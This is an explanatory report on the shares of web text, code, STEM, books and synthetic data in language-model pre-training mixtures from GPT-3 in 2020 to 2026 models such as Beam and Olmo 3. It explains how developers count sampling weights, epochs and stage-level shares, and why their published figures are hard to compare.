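# Pre-training data for language models from GPT-3 to 2026: the changing shares of web text, code, STEM and synthetic data

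## What a pre-training data mixture is and how its shares are counted

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. During pre-training, it learns to do this on a very large corpus, nowadays several trillion words or more. During post-training, which comes next and is far shorter, developers turn it into an assistant or an agent that follows instructions. The pre-training corpus combines web pages, program code, scientific papers, books, mathematics and, increasingly, text generated by other models. The data mixture is the list of these sources and the share of training that each one supplies.

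Pre-training mixtures have changed a good deal since 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on filtered web pages, two collections of books and Wikipedia, with no separate entry for code. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose corpus covers web text, code, science and engineering text, reasoning, books and synthetic data, meaning text that a language model wrote or rewrote. The size of this change depends partly on how developers count each share, and their methods differ.

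### Tokens, base models and post-training

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. At every position, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to lower the average loss. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text. Almost any text can therefore be used for training, and the developer has to decide which text is worth the computing time.

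The corpus has to be large because most sequences of even three or four words are quite rare, and estimating probabilities accurately takes an enormous number of examples (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*).

The model that pre-training produces is called the base model. It continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may answer or add three more questions, because its training data contains documents of both kinds. Brown and colleagues got GPT-3 to do useful tasks in this state by putting worked examples, typically 10 to 100, before the case they wanted solved. Post-training makes such examples unnecessary for most purposes. The developer trains the base model further on examples of good responses and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

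Most of the computing is done before that point. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, say that training the base model took over 90% of their computing. A developer who picks a poor mixture rarely has the resources to repeat the whole run.

### Sampling weights and epochs

*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a mixture as a set of non-negative weights that add up to one. Each weight is the probability of drawing training text from a given source. A common default is to make the weights proportional to size, so that a source with twice as many tokens is drawn twice as often. The advantage is that, for a fixed amount of training, this keeps the heaviest reuse of any one source as low as possible.

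The size of a source mostly reflects how easy it was to collect. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's public archive of web pages, supplied 410 billion of the roughly 499 billion tokens available for GPT-3. If sources had been sampled in proportion to their size, it would have made up about 82% of the training data. Brown and colleagues set its share at 60% because they had found that lightly filtered web text was lower in quality than curated collections. They sampled the sources they rated more highly two or three times, and accepted "a small amount of overfitting in exchange for higher quality training data". Overfitting here means the model starts to memorise particular documents.

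In 2020, the decision not to sample datasets in proportion to their size was largely a matter of judgement, but it now has experimental support. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) trained one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from 64 groups of data. Its best mixture beat size-proportional sampling by 12.0% on a suite of test tasks and reached the same final performance in about a third of the training steps. These models are small, so the size of the gain may not carry over to large ones, but the result suggests that proportional sampling wastes a lot of computing.

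A source that gets more than its natural share runs out sooner, and then the model sees it again. An epoch is one full pass over a source, and the number of epochs follows directly from the weight:

epochs of source *i* = (sampling weight of *i* × total training tokens) / tokens in source *i*

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. For Common Crawl, the formula gives 0.60 × 300 billion / 410 billion = 0.44, so the model saw less than half of the filtered web text that OpenAI had prepared. For Books2, one of the two book collections, it also gives 0.08 × 300 billion / 55 billion = 0.44. The published table has 0.43 for Books2, presumably because the weight was rounded. Common Crawl supplied more than seven times as many training tokens as Books2, but the model saw about the same fraction of each, so a source's share of training doesn't show how heavily the source was used.

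Olmo 3 shows the opposite case. Code made up about 1.5% of Ettinger and colleagues' cleaned pool of text (137 billion of 9.31 trillion tokens), but 6.89% of the mixture they trained on (409 billion tokens). The model therefore trained on the code about three times, but on only a little over half of the web pool. These figures are averages, since the developers could drop the worst documents within a single web topic and repeat the best. Under one of their example curves, they would discard the bottom 40% and use the top 5% seven times.

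Repetition also limits how much weight a developer can give a source. Experiments from 2023 found that up to about four epochs of a source are nearly as valuable as fresh text, and *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that this number of epochs rises with the amount of training per parameter. For a coding model from the software company JetBrains, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026, *Mellum2 Technical Report*) repeated no dataset more than four times because they saw no further gain. By the epoch formula, 137 billion tokens of code repeated up to four times can fill at most about 9% of a run of 5.93 trillion tokens. A developer who wants a larger share has to find new code, have a model write some, or train on fewer tokens.

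### Shares of a stage and shares of a run

GPT-3 had one mixture from start to finish. Many recent developers divide pre-training into stages and give each stage a mixture of its own, so a single model can have several different "shares of code". A stage share is a source's share of the tokens in one stage. The run-level share is its share of all pre-training tokens, and it weights each stage by its length:

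run-level share of source *i* = sum over stages of (share of *i* in the stage × tokens in the stage) / total tokens in all stages

Suppose a developer trains for 8 trillion tokens on mostly web text, and then for 2 trillion on a mixture with far more code.

| Source | Stage 1 (8 trillion tokens) | Stage 2 (2 trillion tokens) | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Code | 10% | 40% | 16% |
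| Everything else | 10% | 30% | 14% |

For code the sum is (0.10 × 8 + 0.40 × 2) / 10 = 0.16, or 16%. A plain average of the two stage shares would give 25%, which is far too high because the second stage is only a quarter as long as the first. Code's share rises from 10% to 40%, but each stage supplies the same 0.8 trillion tokens of code. The last column shows what made up most of the model's training data. The stage shares are better evidence of what the developer wanted the model to be good at by the end of training, because the most recent data has a large effect. Comparing a late-stage figure for one model with a run-level figure for another is therefore misleading.

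### Why shares from different reports do not line up

Even two figures that both cover a first stage may measure different things. Kojic and colleagues put "web and general knowledge" at about 70% of the first phase of Mellum 2, but that category includes synthetic web text, educational PDFs, rewritten Wikipedia pages and instruction data. The first-stage mixture of Olmo 3 is 76.1% Common Crawl, with academic PDFs and Wikipedia counted separately. The six-point gap between the two figures therefore doesn't measure a difference in web text.

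One developer can also sort the same data in two ways. In the second stage of A.X K2, code is 7.35% of the mixture in SK Telecom's table by language, which lists code alongside English, Korean and other languages, but 18.83% in its table by content. The most likely reason is that a programming exercise with a long explanation counts as English in the first table and as code in the second. Labels also change between models. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on the company's previous model, lists encyclopedias at 14.84% of the first stage and academic literature at 0.66%. For A.X K2, academic papers are 16.69%, and encyclopedias are included in a remainder of 0.73%. The company may have replaced one kind of text with the other or moved documents from one category to another, and the percentages alone do not show which.

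Code and mathematics are especially hard to separate from web text because much of both appears on ordinary web pages. The code in *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, consists of code-rich web pages and files from software repositories, and the code in Mellum 2 also includes pages from Common Crawl. In Olmo 3, the code row contains only files from GitHub, while "Software Development" is one of the topics within the web text. However, Ettinger and colleagues list FineMath, a set of mathematical pages from Common Crawl, separately from the web text. Counting it as web text would raise the web share from 76.1% to 78.7%. This difference is small, but it could be much larger for a developer who extracts more code and mathematics from the web.

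Rephrased text raises the same problem on a bigger scale. Developers now often have a model rewrite web pages in another style while keeping the content, and the result can reasonably count as web text or as synthetic data. Nemotron-CC, a family of datasets that the chip company Nvidia builds from Common Crawl, contains both original and rewritten pages. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) lists Nemotron-CC as "Web Data". *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) counts the two kinds separately. Its late-stage pool has about 222 billion tokens of high-quality synthetic web data from this family and about 25 billion of high-quality web data. A.X K2's English web text comes mainly from Nemotron-CC v2.1. The table that breaks down its data by category has a row for web text but none for synthetic text, so its web share may well include rewritten pages.

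According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI rephrased web text to produce about 6.5 trillion tokens for a training mix of 20 trillion. If all of that text went into the mix, labelling it synthetic instead of web would move roughly a third of the corpus from one category to the other.

Shares also depend on the tokenizer, which determines how many tokens a text contains. SK Telecom warns that its token counts may not match those given by the publishers of the same datasets. JetBrains designed the vocabulary of Mellum 2's tokenizer to cover programming languages well, so it probably needs fewer tokens than a general tokenizer for the same code file. In a corpus of 800 billion tokens of prose and 200 billion of code, switching to a tokenizer that uses a quarter fewer tokens for code and the same number for prose would reduce code's share from 20%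 to just under 16%, even though the text is the same.

Published shares may also describe the planned mixture rather than the data used. SK Telecom gives the planned composition of each stage of A.X K2, but the first stage stopped after 6.4 trillion of about 8 trillion scheduled tokens. Training of the larger Olmo 3 model stopped at 5.5 trillion of 5.93 trillion tokens. Stopping early barely changes a stage's percentages if the sources are well shuffled, but it shortens the stage and so changes every source's share of the whole run. Other tables give both the size of a dataset and the amount used. For the looped models, Nemotron-CC had 6,386 billion tokens, of which training used 4,404 billion. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists one synthetic collection as 1,353.5 billion "effective" tokens, which is about 271 billion tokens seen five times.

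Some training set-ups mask part of the text, so that the model reads it but is not trained to predict it. A source's share of the tokens sampled can then differ from its share of the tokens that count towards the loss. In one experiment in *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), mathematics made up half of the tokens sampled but only 43.58% of those that counted towards the loss.

Finally, developers differ on where pre-training ends. SK Telecom's total of about 8.2 trillion tokens for A.X K2 includes the late stages that teach the model to handle long documents. Mellum 2's total of 10.65 trillion tokens covers three phases and excludes the long-document training that follows. Instruction-format text also makes the boundary with post-training less clear, since it makes up 22.49% of the second stage of A.X K2.

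Developers rarely publish enough detail for others to re-sort their data into common categories. This report therefore uses each developer's own labels and specifies whether a figure covers one training stage or the whole run.

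## Recipes from 2020 to 2023

Between 2020 and early 2023, the developers of several large models published how much of their training data came from each source. The table compares five of these models with the Pile, a public dataset. "Web pages" means general crawls of the web, and C4 is a cleaned copy of a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot.

| Recipe | Training tokens | Web pages | Source code | Other sources |
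|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 300 billion | 82%: Common Crawl 60%, WebText2 22% | none listed | Books1 8%, Books2 8%, Wikipedia 3% |
| The Pile (EleutherAI, 2021) | dataset only, 825 GiB of text | 28.1%: Pile-CC 18.11%, OpenWebText2 10.01% | GitHub 7.59% | PubMed Central 14.40%, Books3 12.07%, arXiv 8.96%, court opinions 6.12%, Stack Exchange 5.13%, patents 3.65%, PubMed abstracts 3.07%, twelve smaller sources 10.9% |
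| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 300 billion | 58%: MassiveWeb 48%, C4 10% | GitHub 3% | Books 27%, news 10%, Wikipedia 2% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia, 2022) | 270 billion | 58.3%: three Common Crawl sets 38.1%, OpenWebText2 19.3%, CC-Stories 0.9% | GitHub 1.6% | Three book collections 16.2%, RealNews 9.0%, Stack Exchange 5.7%, Wikipedia 4.8%, PubMed abstracts 2.9%, arXiv 1.4%, grant abstracts 0.2% |
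| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 780 billion | 27% | GitHub 5% | Social media conversations 50%, books 13%, Wikipedia 4%, news 1% |
| LLaMA (Meta, 2023) | 1.4 trillion for the two largest models | 82%: Common Crawl 67%, C4 15% | GitHub 4.5% | Wikipedia 4.5%, books 4.5%, arXiv 2.5%, Stack Exchange 2% |

From top to bottom, the share of web pages is 82%, 28%, 58%, 27% and 82%. The share of source code stays below 10%. The web share depended mostly on what each developer hoped to gain from the other sources and, in Meta's case, also on which sources it was willing to use.

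### GPT-3: web text cleaned in three steps

Two of GPT-3's five sources, Common Crawl and WebText2, are web text, and together they supplied about 82% of the tokens used in training. WebText2 extends an earlier OpenAI collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Understanding LLMs* (2024) also gives a figure of 82%, but for Common Crawl's share of the tokens available. Neither code nor scientific papers had a source of their own, although some of both certainly reached the model through ordinary web pages.

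Brown and colleagues took three steps to raise the quality of this data. They began by filtering Common Crawl for pages that resembled text they already trusted. They trained a simple classifier to tell WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books apart from unfiltered Common Crawl, and it gave every page a score between 0 and 1. A fixed cut-off would have removed everything unlike the reference texts, so they added some chance to the decision. For each page they drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small values and occasionally a large one, and kept the page if the number was greater than one minus its score. With the setting they chose, this works out as:

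chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)^(−9)

The filter kept every page with a score of 1. A page with a score of 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, one with a score of 0.5 had a chance of under 3%, and one with a score of 0 had a chance of about one in 500. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from 41 monthly crawls and ended with 570 gigabytes, or roughly 400 billion tokens. According to Brown and colleagues, the filtering lowered the loss on a range of text from outside the training data.

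The second step was fuzzy deduplication, which removes documents that overlap heavily with others. It used MinHash, which reduces each document to a short list of numbers. The more content two documents share, the more of these numbers are likely to match. OpenAI applied this within each dataset and also removed WebText pages from Common Crawl, which together reduced the data by about 10% on average. Near-copies waste computing and encourage memorisation. They also make held-out loss less reliable, because a model can score well on a held-out document if it trained on a near-copy.

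In the third step, Brown and colleagues added the curated sources: WebText2, the two book collections and English Wikipedia. They said they wanted known high-quality text that would make the mixture more diverse, and they did not tie the books or Wikipedia to any particular skill.

The filter measures a page's quality by how closely it resembles Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. DeepMind decided against such a classifier for Gopher. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) worried in *Scaling Language Models* that it could favour the writing of some groups and remove dialects. They instead used simple rules, such as discarding pages with fewer than 50 words or too many repeated lines.

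### The Pile and the argument for variety

In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) gave a different reason not to rely on Common Crawl. They argued that a model learns a new field from fairly little text, so a mixture of many smaller, specialised collections should give it broader knowledge than one huge crawl. The research group EleutherAI built the Pile dataset from 22 sources. PubMed Central, PubMed abstracts and arXiv, which cover medicine and the mathematical sciences, together supplied 26.4% of it, almost as much as the web pages.

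The Pile's developers gave a reason for most of the sources:

- **GitHub:** GPT-3 could already write plausible code without a dedicated code source, so they hoped that adding one would improve performance on programming tasks.
- **arXiv:** They wanted good text and mathematical knowledge, and a model that could write in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most papers there, would help researchers.
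- **PubMed Central:** They had medical applications in mind.
- **Books3:** Whole books were for learning long-range context and coherent storytelling.
- **Stack Exchange:** This network of question-and-answer sites was meant to improve question answering in many subjects, from programming to gardening.
- **DeepMind Mathematics:** Large models were weak at mathematics, perhaps because their training data held few problems, so EleutherAI included a set of them at 1.24%.
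- **Film subtitles and chat logs:** These provided dialogue and spontaneous conversation.

Gao and colleagues also tried to measure what GPT-3 had missed. They could not simply compare its losses on different sources, since some kinds of text are harder to predict than others for any model. They therefore trained a smaller model on the Pile and used it as a yardstick, with OpenWebText2 as the reference because it resembles GPT-3's own training data:

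gap on a source = (GPT-3's loss on the source − GPT-3's loss on OpenWebText2) − (the smaller model's loss on the source − its loss on OpenWebText2)

A large gap means GPT-3 predicted the source less well than its difficulty alone would explain. The gaps were largest for research papers, specialised text such as court opinions and patents, and text that isn't ordinary prose, such as code and mathematics problems. They were close to zero for books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl pages. Gao and colleagues call the measure a proxy, because a larger model may improve more on some kinds of text than on others.

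The Pile paper made a more controlled comparison by training three models of 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 gigabytes of text each: one on the Pile, one on raw English Common Crawl and one on CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. The table gives the results in bits per byte, a form of the loss that does not depend on the tokenizer and for which lower values are better.

| Test text | Trained on the Pile | Trained on raw Common Crawl | Trained on CC-100 |
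|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.65 |
| arXiv | 0.79 | 1.26 | 1.82 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 1.52 | 2.62 | 3.18 |
| Common Crawl pages (Pile-CC) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.09 |

The first model's advantage on code and papers is unsurprising, since only it had trained on GitHub and arXiv directly. The last row shows that cutting web pages to 28% of the mixture did not make the model any worse at predicting web pages. It also did about as well as the CC-100 model on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a story passage, scoring 50.1% against 49.7%. At this small scale, the added variety does not seem to have hurt performance on ordinary prose.

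Training on raw Common Crawl also gave better results on code, papers and mathematics than training on the filtered version, CC-100. The CC-100 filter scores pages with a language model trained on Wikipedia and discards those that are too hard or too easy for the model to predict. Gao and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the variety in the text. GPT-3's filter also used Wikipedia as a reference and may have discarded technical pages for similar reasons, although its random element would have kept a few.

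The Pile's shares are percentages of bytes, but the model developers generally counted tokens. Code needs more tokens for the same number of bytes. Rae and colleagues measured 2.35 bytes per token for GitHub files with GPT-2's tokenizer, and the Pile as a whole averages about 3.4. GitHub's 7.59% of the bytes would therefore be roughly 11% of the tokens.

### Less code and science in the models that followed

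Microsoft and Nvidia took 11 of their 15 datasets for Megatron-Turing NLG from the Pile, but gave them very different weights. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) reports that they left out PubMed Central and reduced arXiv to 1.4% of training and GitHub to 1.6%. They added two further Common Crawl snapshots, which supplied 28.7%. They say they chose the parts of the Pile with the highest relative quality, but do not give a purpose for each source. Training covered about a fifth of the prepared arXiv and GitHub text, but went through OpenWebText2 3.6 times.

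Smith and colleagues also reused GPT-3's filtering rule but loosened it by lowering the exponent from 9 to 3. A page with a score of 0.5 then had a 30% chance of being kept, compared with less than 3% for GPT-3. They inspected the results by hand and found them acceptable, and the looser setting let them reach their target of around 150 billion tokens from two snapshots.

For DeepMind's Gopher, Rae and colleagues set GitHub at 3% of the training data because they wanted the model to "train primarily on text but still be exposed to code". They fixed Wikipedia at 2%, enough for a full pass, and tried seven ways of dividing the remaining 95% between their own web crawl, C4, books and news. They compared the losses on Wikipedia articles, LAMBADA, C4 web pages and a set of news summaries. More books lowered the loss on LAMBADA and more C4 lowered it on C4, and they chose a balance that did well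 on all four tests. The experiment could not have shown whether a larger share of code would help, because every candidate mixture had 3% code and no test involved programming.

Four of the six largest sites in MassiveWeb, the DeepMind web crawl used to train Gopher, were academic or scientific, although the developers had not aimed for this. GitHub and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, each supplied about 0.3% of the crawl. Still, Rae and colleagues found that increasing model size improved mathematical and logical reasoning less than reading comprehension or fact-checking.

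### Conversations in Google's models

PaLM's web share of 27% is the lowest in the table. Most of the rest was social media conversations rather than technical text, at 50% of the dataset, according to the full breakdown in VentureBeat's *Google sets the bar for AI language models with PaLM*. The dataset builds on those of two earlier Google models, LaMDA and GLaM. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, give nearly the same shares for PaLM, but put web text at 28%, probably because they counted the 1% of news as web text.

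Google built LaMDA for dialogue. According to *LaMDA* (2022), half of its pre-training data was dialogue from public forums, which was meant to make the model more robust in conversation. Another 12.5% came from programming sites, such as tutorials and question-and-answer pages, so that the model could still do other tasks like generating code.

GLaM was a general model, and 28% of its mixture was conversations. Filtered web pages made up 42%, books 20%, Wikipedia 6%, and forums and news 2% each. The mixture had no code source. Du, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *GLaM*, chose the weights according to how well a small model did with each source, and avoided repeating small sources such as Wikipedia too often.

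It is less clear why conversations should make up half of PaLM's data. Synced (2022) describes the corpus as representing a wide variety of language uses, which would justify including conversations but hardly explains a 50% share. VentureBeat questioned whether the selection matched Google's goals and noted that Google chose web pages by quality score but did not appear to do the same for conversations.

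Social media posts also come from the internet, and counting them as web text would raise PaLM's web share to 77%, close to GPT-3's. Code made up 5% of PaLM's data but may have mattered more than that share suggests. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, wrote that PaLM matched Codex, OpenAI's code-trained version of GPT-3, after training on a fiftieth as much Python code.

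### LLaMA and the return to web text

Meta trained LLaMA only on publicly available data that was compatible with an open release. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) noted in *LLaMA* that most other developers used data that was not public or had little documentation, such as "Books – 2TB" or "Social media conversations". Books made up 27% of Gopher's mixture and conversations 50% of PaLM's, so the restriction excluded much of the data that had replaced web pages in those models. This probably explains part of LLaMA's return to 82% web pages.

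Meta used C4 alongside its own processing of Common Crawl because early experiments showed that combining differently cleaned versions of the web improved performance. It added arXiv papers for scientific content, and Stack Exchange for good questions and answers on subjects from computer science to chemistry. For GitHub, Touvron and colleagues describe the licences and the filtering but give no specific purpose. They say they mostly reused sources that had already worked for other models.

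The largest LLaMA model scored a few points below PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Touvron and colleagues suggested that this could be because they had used only 177 gigabytes of books and papers, while the other developers had used up to 2 terabytes of books. They did not test this explanation, and PaLM was also about eight times as large as the LLaMA model.

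Because the dataset's sources were public, other developers could reproduce it. The RedPajama project did so in 2023, producing a version with 1.2 trillion tokens, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023).

### Why code stayed below a tenth

Developers' own figures usually put code at about 3 to 8% of the data for general models that included it as a source in this period. The share was 3% for Gopher, 4.5% for LLaMA, 5% for PaLM and 7.59% for the Pile, and Longpre and colleagues put Chinchilla at 4%. Megatron-Turing NLG had less code, at 1.6%, and BLOOM, an open multilingual model, had more, at about 11%. *BLOOM* (2022) lists 175 gigabytes of program code in a corpus of 1.61 terabytes. LaMDA's share was 12.5%, but this was web pages about programming, not source files. Counting Stack Exchange as code, as some classifications do, would raise LLaMA to 6.5% and the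 Pile to 12.7%.

These shares were low even though the developers could have used far more code. DeepMind had 422 billion tokens from GitHub and used about 9 billion of them, or 2%. Meta used 64% of its GitHub data, even though it trained on its books and Wikipedia data more than twice. By contrast, Olmo 3 was trained on its code about three times in 2025.

The number of code tokens grew because training runs became longer. Multiplying code's share of each mixture by the number of training tokens gives about 4 billion code tokens for Megatron-Turing NLG, 9 billion for Gopher, 39 billion for PaLM and 63 billion for LLaMA. LLaMA was trained on seven times as much code as Gopher, although code's share of its mixture was only one and a half times as large.

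Developers generally made separate models for programming and science. Longpre and colleagues put code at 100% of the data for DeepMind's AlphaCode and 40% for Salesforce's CodeGen, and academic text at 84% for Meta's Galactica and 95% for Google's Minerva. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens of arXiv papers and mathematical web pages.

Experiments at the time gave little reason to change this. Longpre and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of the Pile with different sources removed, and found that web text and books helped most. They recommended collecting more of both, although their best models used every source. But they mainly tested the models on 30 question-answering datasets, after further training on each task. Such tests would tend to favour broad prose, and could not show how much training on code improves programming ability.

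Public breakdowns of training data became rarer in 2023. Meta said it trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens of public text but did not give each source's share, and OpenAI gave no breakdown for GPT-4, as *Chasing Shadows* (2025) records.

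## Recipes since 2024 and what developers no longer disclose

The data breakdowns that developers have published since 2023 use less uniform categories. The table below gives five recipes with figures for at least the main part of pre-training. Meta's figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and Nvidia's from *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared set of categories for the first-stage mixtures of Olmo 3 and Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University. The most recent figures come from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a 501-billion-parameter model that the American company Reflection built for coding, reasoning and agent work.

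| Recipe | Web or general text | Code | Mathematics and science | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | "General knowledge", about 50% | 17% | Mathematics and reasoning 25% | Multilingual text 8% |
| Nemotron-4 (Nvidia, 2024) | English text of all kinds 70% | 15% | No separate entry | Multilingual text 15% |
| Marin, first phase (2025) | Web text 92.6% | 6.1% | Mathematics 1.3% | None |
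| Olmo 3, first stage (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | Web text 76.9% | 7.1% | Academic PDFs 12.6%, mathematics 3.4% | None |
| Beam (Reflection, 2026) | Web text 40%: English 35%, other languages 5% | 35.47% | STEM 23.87% | 0.65% |

For Olmo 3, Yamaguchi and colleagues' figures for web text and code are within a point of those that Ettinger and colleagues published themselves.

The figures in the first column range from 92.6% down to 40%, but they measure different things, and the two lowest leave out a good deal of text that came from web pages. The range therefore doesn't by itself show that some developers have largely moved away from web text.

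### General knowledge and web text

Llama 3's categories describe what a text is about. Meta trained a classifier to sort its web data by type of information and used it to reduce the share of subjects that are over-represented online, such as arts and entertainment. The 50% for general knowledge presumably leaves out web pages about mathematics or programming and pages in languages other than English, so web pages could have supplied well over half of the training tokens.

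Meta had sorted the data for the first LLaMA by origin, so its shares can't be reliably compared with those in the later breakdown. Web text appears to fall from 82% to 50%, and mathematics and science appear to rise tenfold, from the 2.5% for arXiv to 25%. But LLaMA's web crawl also contained pages of mathematics and reasoning, which Meta did not count separately.

The increase in code is easier to trust. Code made up 6.5% of LLaMA's data, even if all of its Stack Exchange data is counted as code, compared with 17% of Llama 3's. Some of that 17% may be web pages about programming, but it would take a lot of them to account for the whole difference.

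Nemotron-4's web share is also unclear. Its 70% of English text combines web documents, news articles, scientific papers and books, and its 15% of multilingual text covers 53 languages, so the web share could be anything up to 85%. The 15% for code, which covers 43 programming languages, is again the most useful figure. Nvidia used the same blend for two models. *Nemotron-4 15B Technical Report* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) describes the smaller one, which trained on 8 trillion tokens. The larger one trained on 9 trillion, the last trillion in a separate phase of continued pre-training.

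### How much of Beam's data came from web pages

Reflection published enough detail about Beam for readers to estimate how much web text its 40% web share leaves out. The company started with 245 billion raw web pages from Common Crawl and other suppliers. Before the main filtering, it used classifiers to pick out pages about mathematics, code and STEM, which it processed separately. Its code category includes the code pages, and its STEM category appears to include the mathematics and other STEM pages.

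Reflection separated these pages because standard filtering rules, modelled on those that DeepMind wrote for Gopher's web crawl, discard a lot of good technical text. As a test, the company applied these rules to the technical web pages in its final mixture. The rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each subject, about 1.8 trillion in total.

These two figures imply that the final mixture had about 2.0 to 2.3 trillion unique tokens of technical web text (not counting repeated passes over the same text). On average, Beam trained on its code 2.32 times and on its STEM data 2.11 times. If Reflection repeated the technical web pages about as often as the rest of each category, those pages supplied 4.3 to 5.2 trillion of the 23.8 trillion training tokens, or roughly a fifth. Adding the 40% that Reflection labels as web text brings the share of web pages to about 60%.

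| Beam's training data | By Reflection's labels | By origin (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 40% | about 60% |
| Code | 35% | about 31%, from software repositories |
| STEM | 24% | about 9%, mostly from PDFs |

The estimate for code depends on how much web text about code survived filtering. This was at most 0.458 trillion of the 3.647 trillion unique code tokens, so at least 87% of them came from source files and notebooks. Olmo 3's code also consists of repository files, so its 7.1% can fairly be compared with Beam's 31%. For web text, the fairest comparison is Beam's 60% with about 79% for Olmo 3, which includes the mathematical pages that Ettinger and colleagues list separately. The difference is still large, but about half what it would be under the published labels.

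Sampling weights explain only part of Beam's mixture. If Reflection had sampled its final pool in proportion to size, text labelled as web would have made up 52% of the training data and code 27%. The web share was instead 40%, and much of that reduction came from using the multilingual pages less than once on average. Deduplication and filtering had already reduced general English pages from 91% of the crawl's tokens to 69%, not counting text in other languages. Reflection kept about a third of the tokens from STEM pages but under 7% of those from general English pages.

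### Whether web text has lost its dominance

By these figures, general web text lost its majority in Beam and possibly in Llama 3, although web pages of all kinds probably still supplied more than half of Beam's tokens. General web text kept a clear majority in several open recipes, including Marin, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, a small Hugging Face model whose first stage was 79.8% web text. Mellum 2's first phase was about 70% web text, but JetBrains counted some synthetic and educational text in that figure.

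Web text already made up less than 30% of PaLM's data and of the Pile. But in PaLM and Gopher, the rest was mostly conversations, books and news, while almost everything outside Beam's web categories is code or STEM text. Code, mathematics and reasoning make up 42% of Llama 3's data. The clearest change since 2023 is therefore in what developers use alongside general web text, at least in the recipes with the lowest web shares.

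The amount of web text has grown even where its share has shrunk, because models now train on many more tokens. Beam trained on about 9.5 trillion tokens from its two web categories, about eight times as much web text as the first LLaMA and 39 times as much as GPT-3, although web text made up a much larger share of the data for those two models.

The amount of code has grown much faster. Beam trained on 8.4 trillion tokens of code, compared with about 63 billion for LLaMA. The larger Nemotron-4 trained on about 1.2 trillion, or 15% of the 8 trillion tokens in its main phase. Olmo 3's planned first stage included 409 billion, over six times as many as LLaMA, even though code's share was well below a tenth. Developers have also stopped leaving most of their code unused. In 2023, Falcon's developers in Abu Dhabi used about 115 billion of the roughly 1 trillion code tokens they had available,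 whereas Reflection went through its code more than twice.

The leading developers probably use a smaller share of web text than the public record suggests. The recipes with the highest web shares come mainly from research groups that publish their data and train fairly small models. Companies that compete to sell coding agents have more reason to use a lot of code and to keep the proportions secret. Beam is the only recent model in the table that a company built mainly for agentic coding, and it has the lowest share of web text and the highest share of code. One model is too few to establish a pattern, but the other companies' descriptions of their data also suggest less web text and more code.

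First-stage figures can also mislead if the later stages are long. Reflection reports 950 billion tokens of mid-training separately from Beam's 23.8 trillion. Including them would lower the share of text labelled as web by less than two points, even if none of them were web text. The Japanese project LLM-jp divided its run more evenly. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a first phase of 6.3 trillion tokens from a broad mixture and a second of 4.2 trillion from one with more mathematics and code. The second phase was 40% of the run, so the first mixture alone would be a poor guide to the model's training data.

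### Token totals and descriptions in words

Many developers disclose only the total number of tokens and a general description of the sources. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024. It said it had increased the proportions of mathematics and programming since the previous version, but did not publish either one. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3 in 2025. It said the data included coding, STEM, reasoning, books, multilingual text and synthetic data, but did not give their shares. Zhipu AI trained GLM-4.5 on about 23 trillion tokens and listed web pages, social media, books, papers and code repositories as sources. It raised the total to 28.5 trillion for GLM-5.

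These descriptions are useful for following one developer over time. DeepSeek's statement about V3, for example, is good evidence that the share of technical text rose from one version to the next. But it does not show whether code rose from 5% to 10% or from 20% to 30%, so readers cannot use it to compare DeepSeek's share with another company's. A list of sources is even weaker evidence, since a developer may name books first but use very few of them.

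Other companies describe where they got their data. About 70% of the corpus for *Motif 3* (2026), from the Korean company Motif Technologies, comes from Nvidia's public Nemotron datasets. The company collected most of the rest itself, including web documents, STEM material and synthetic examples. The Nemotron datasets also contain several kinds of text, so the 70% figure doesn't show how much of the corpus is web text or code.

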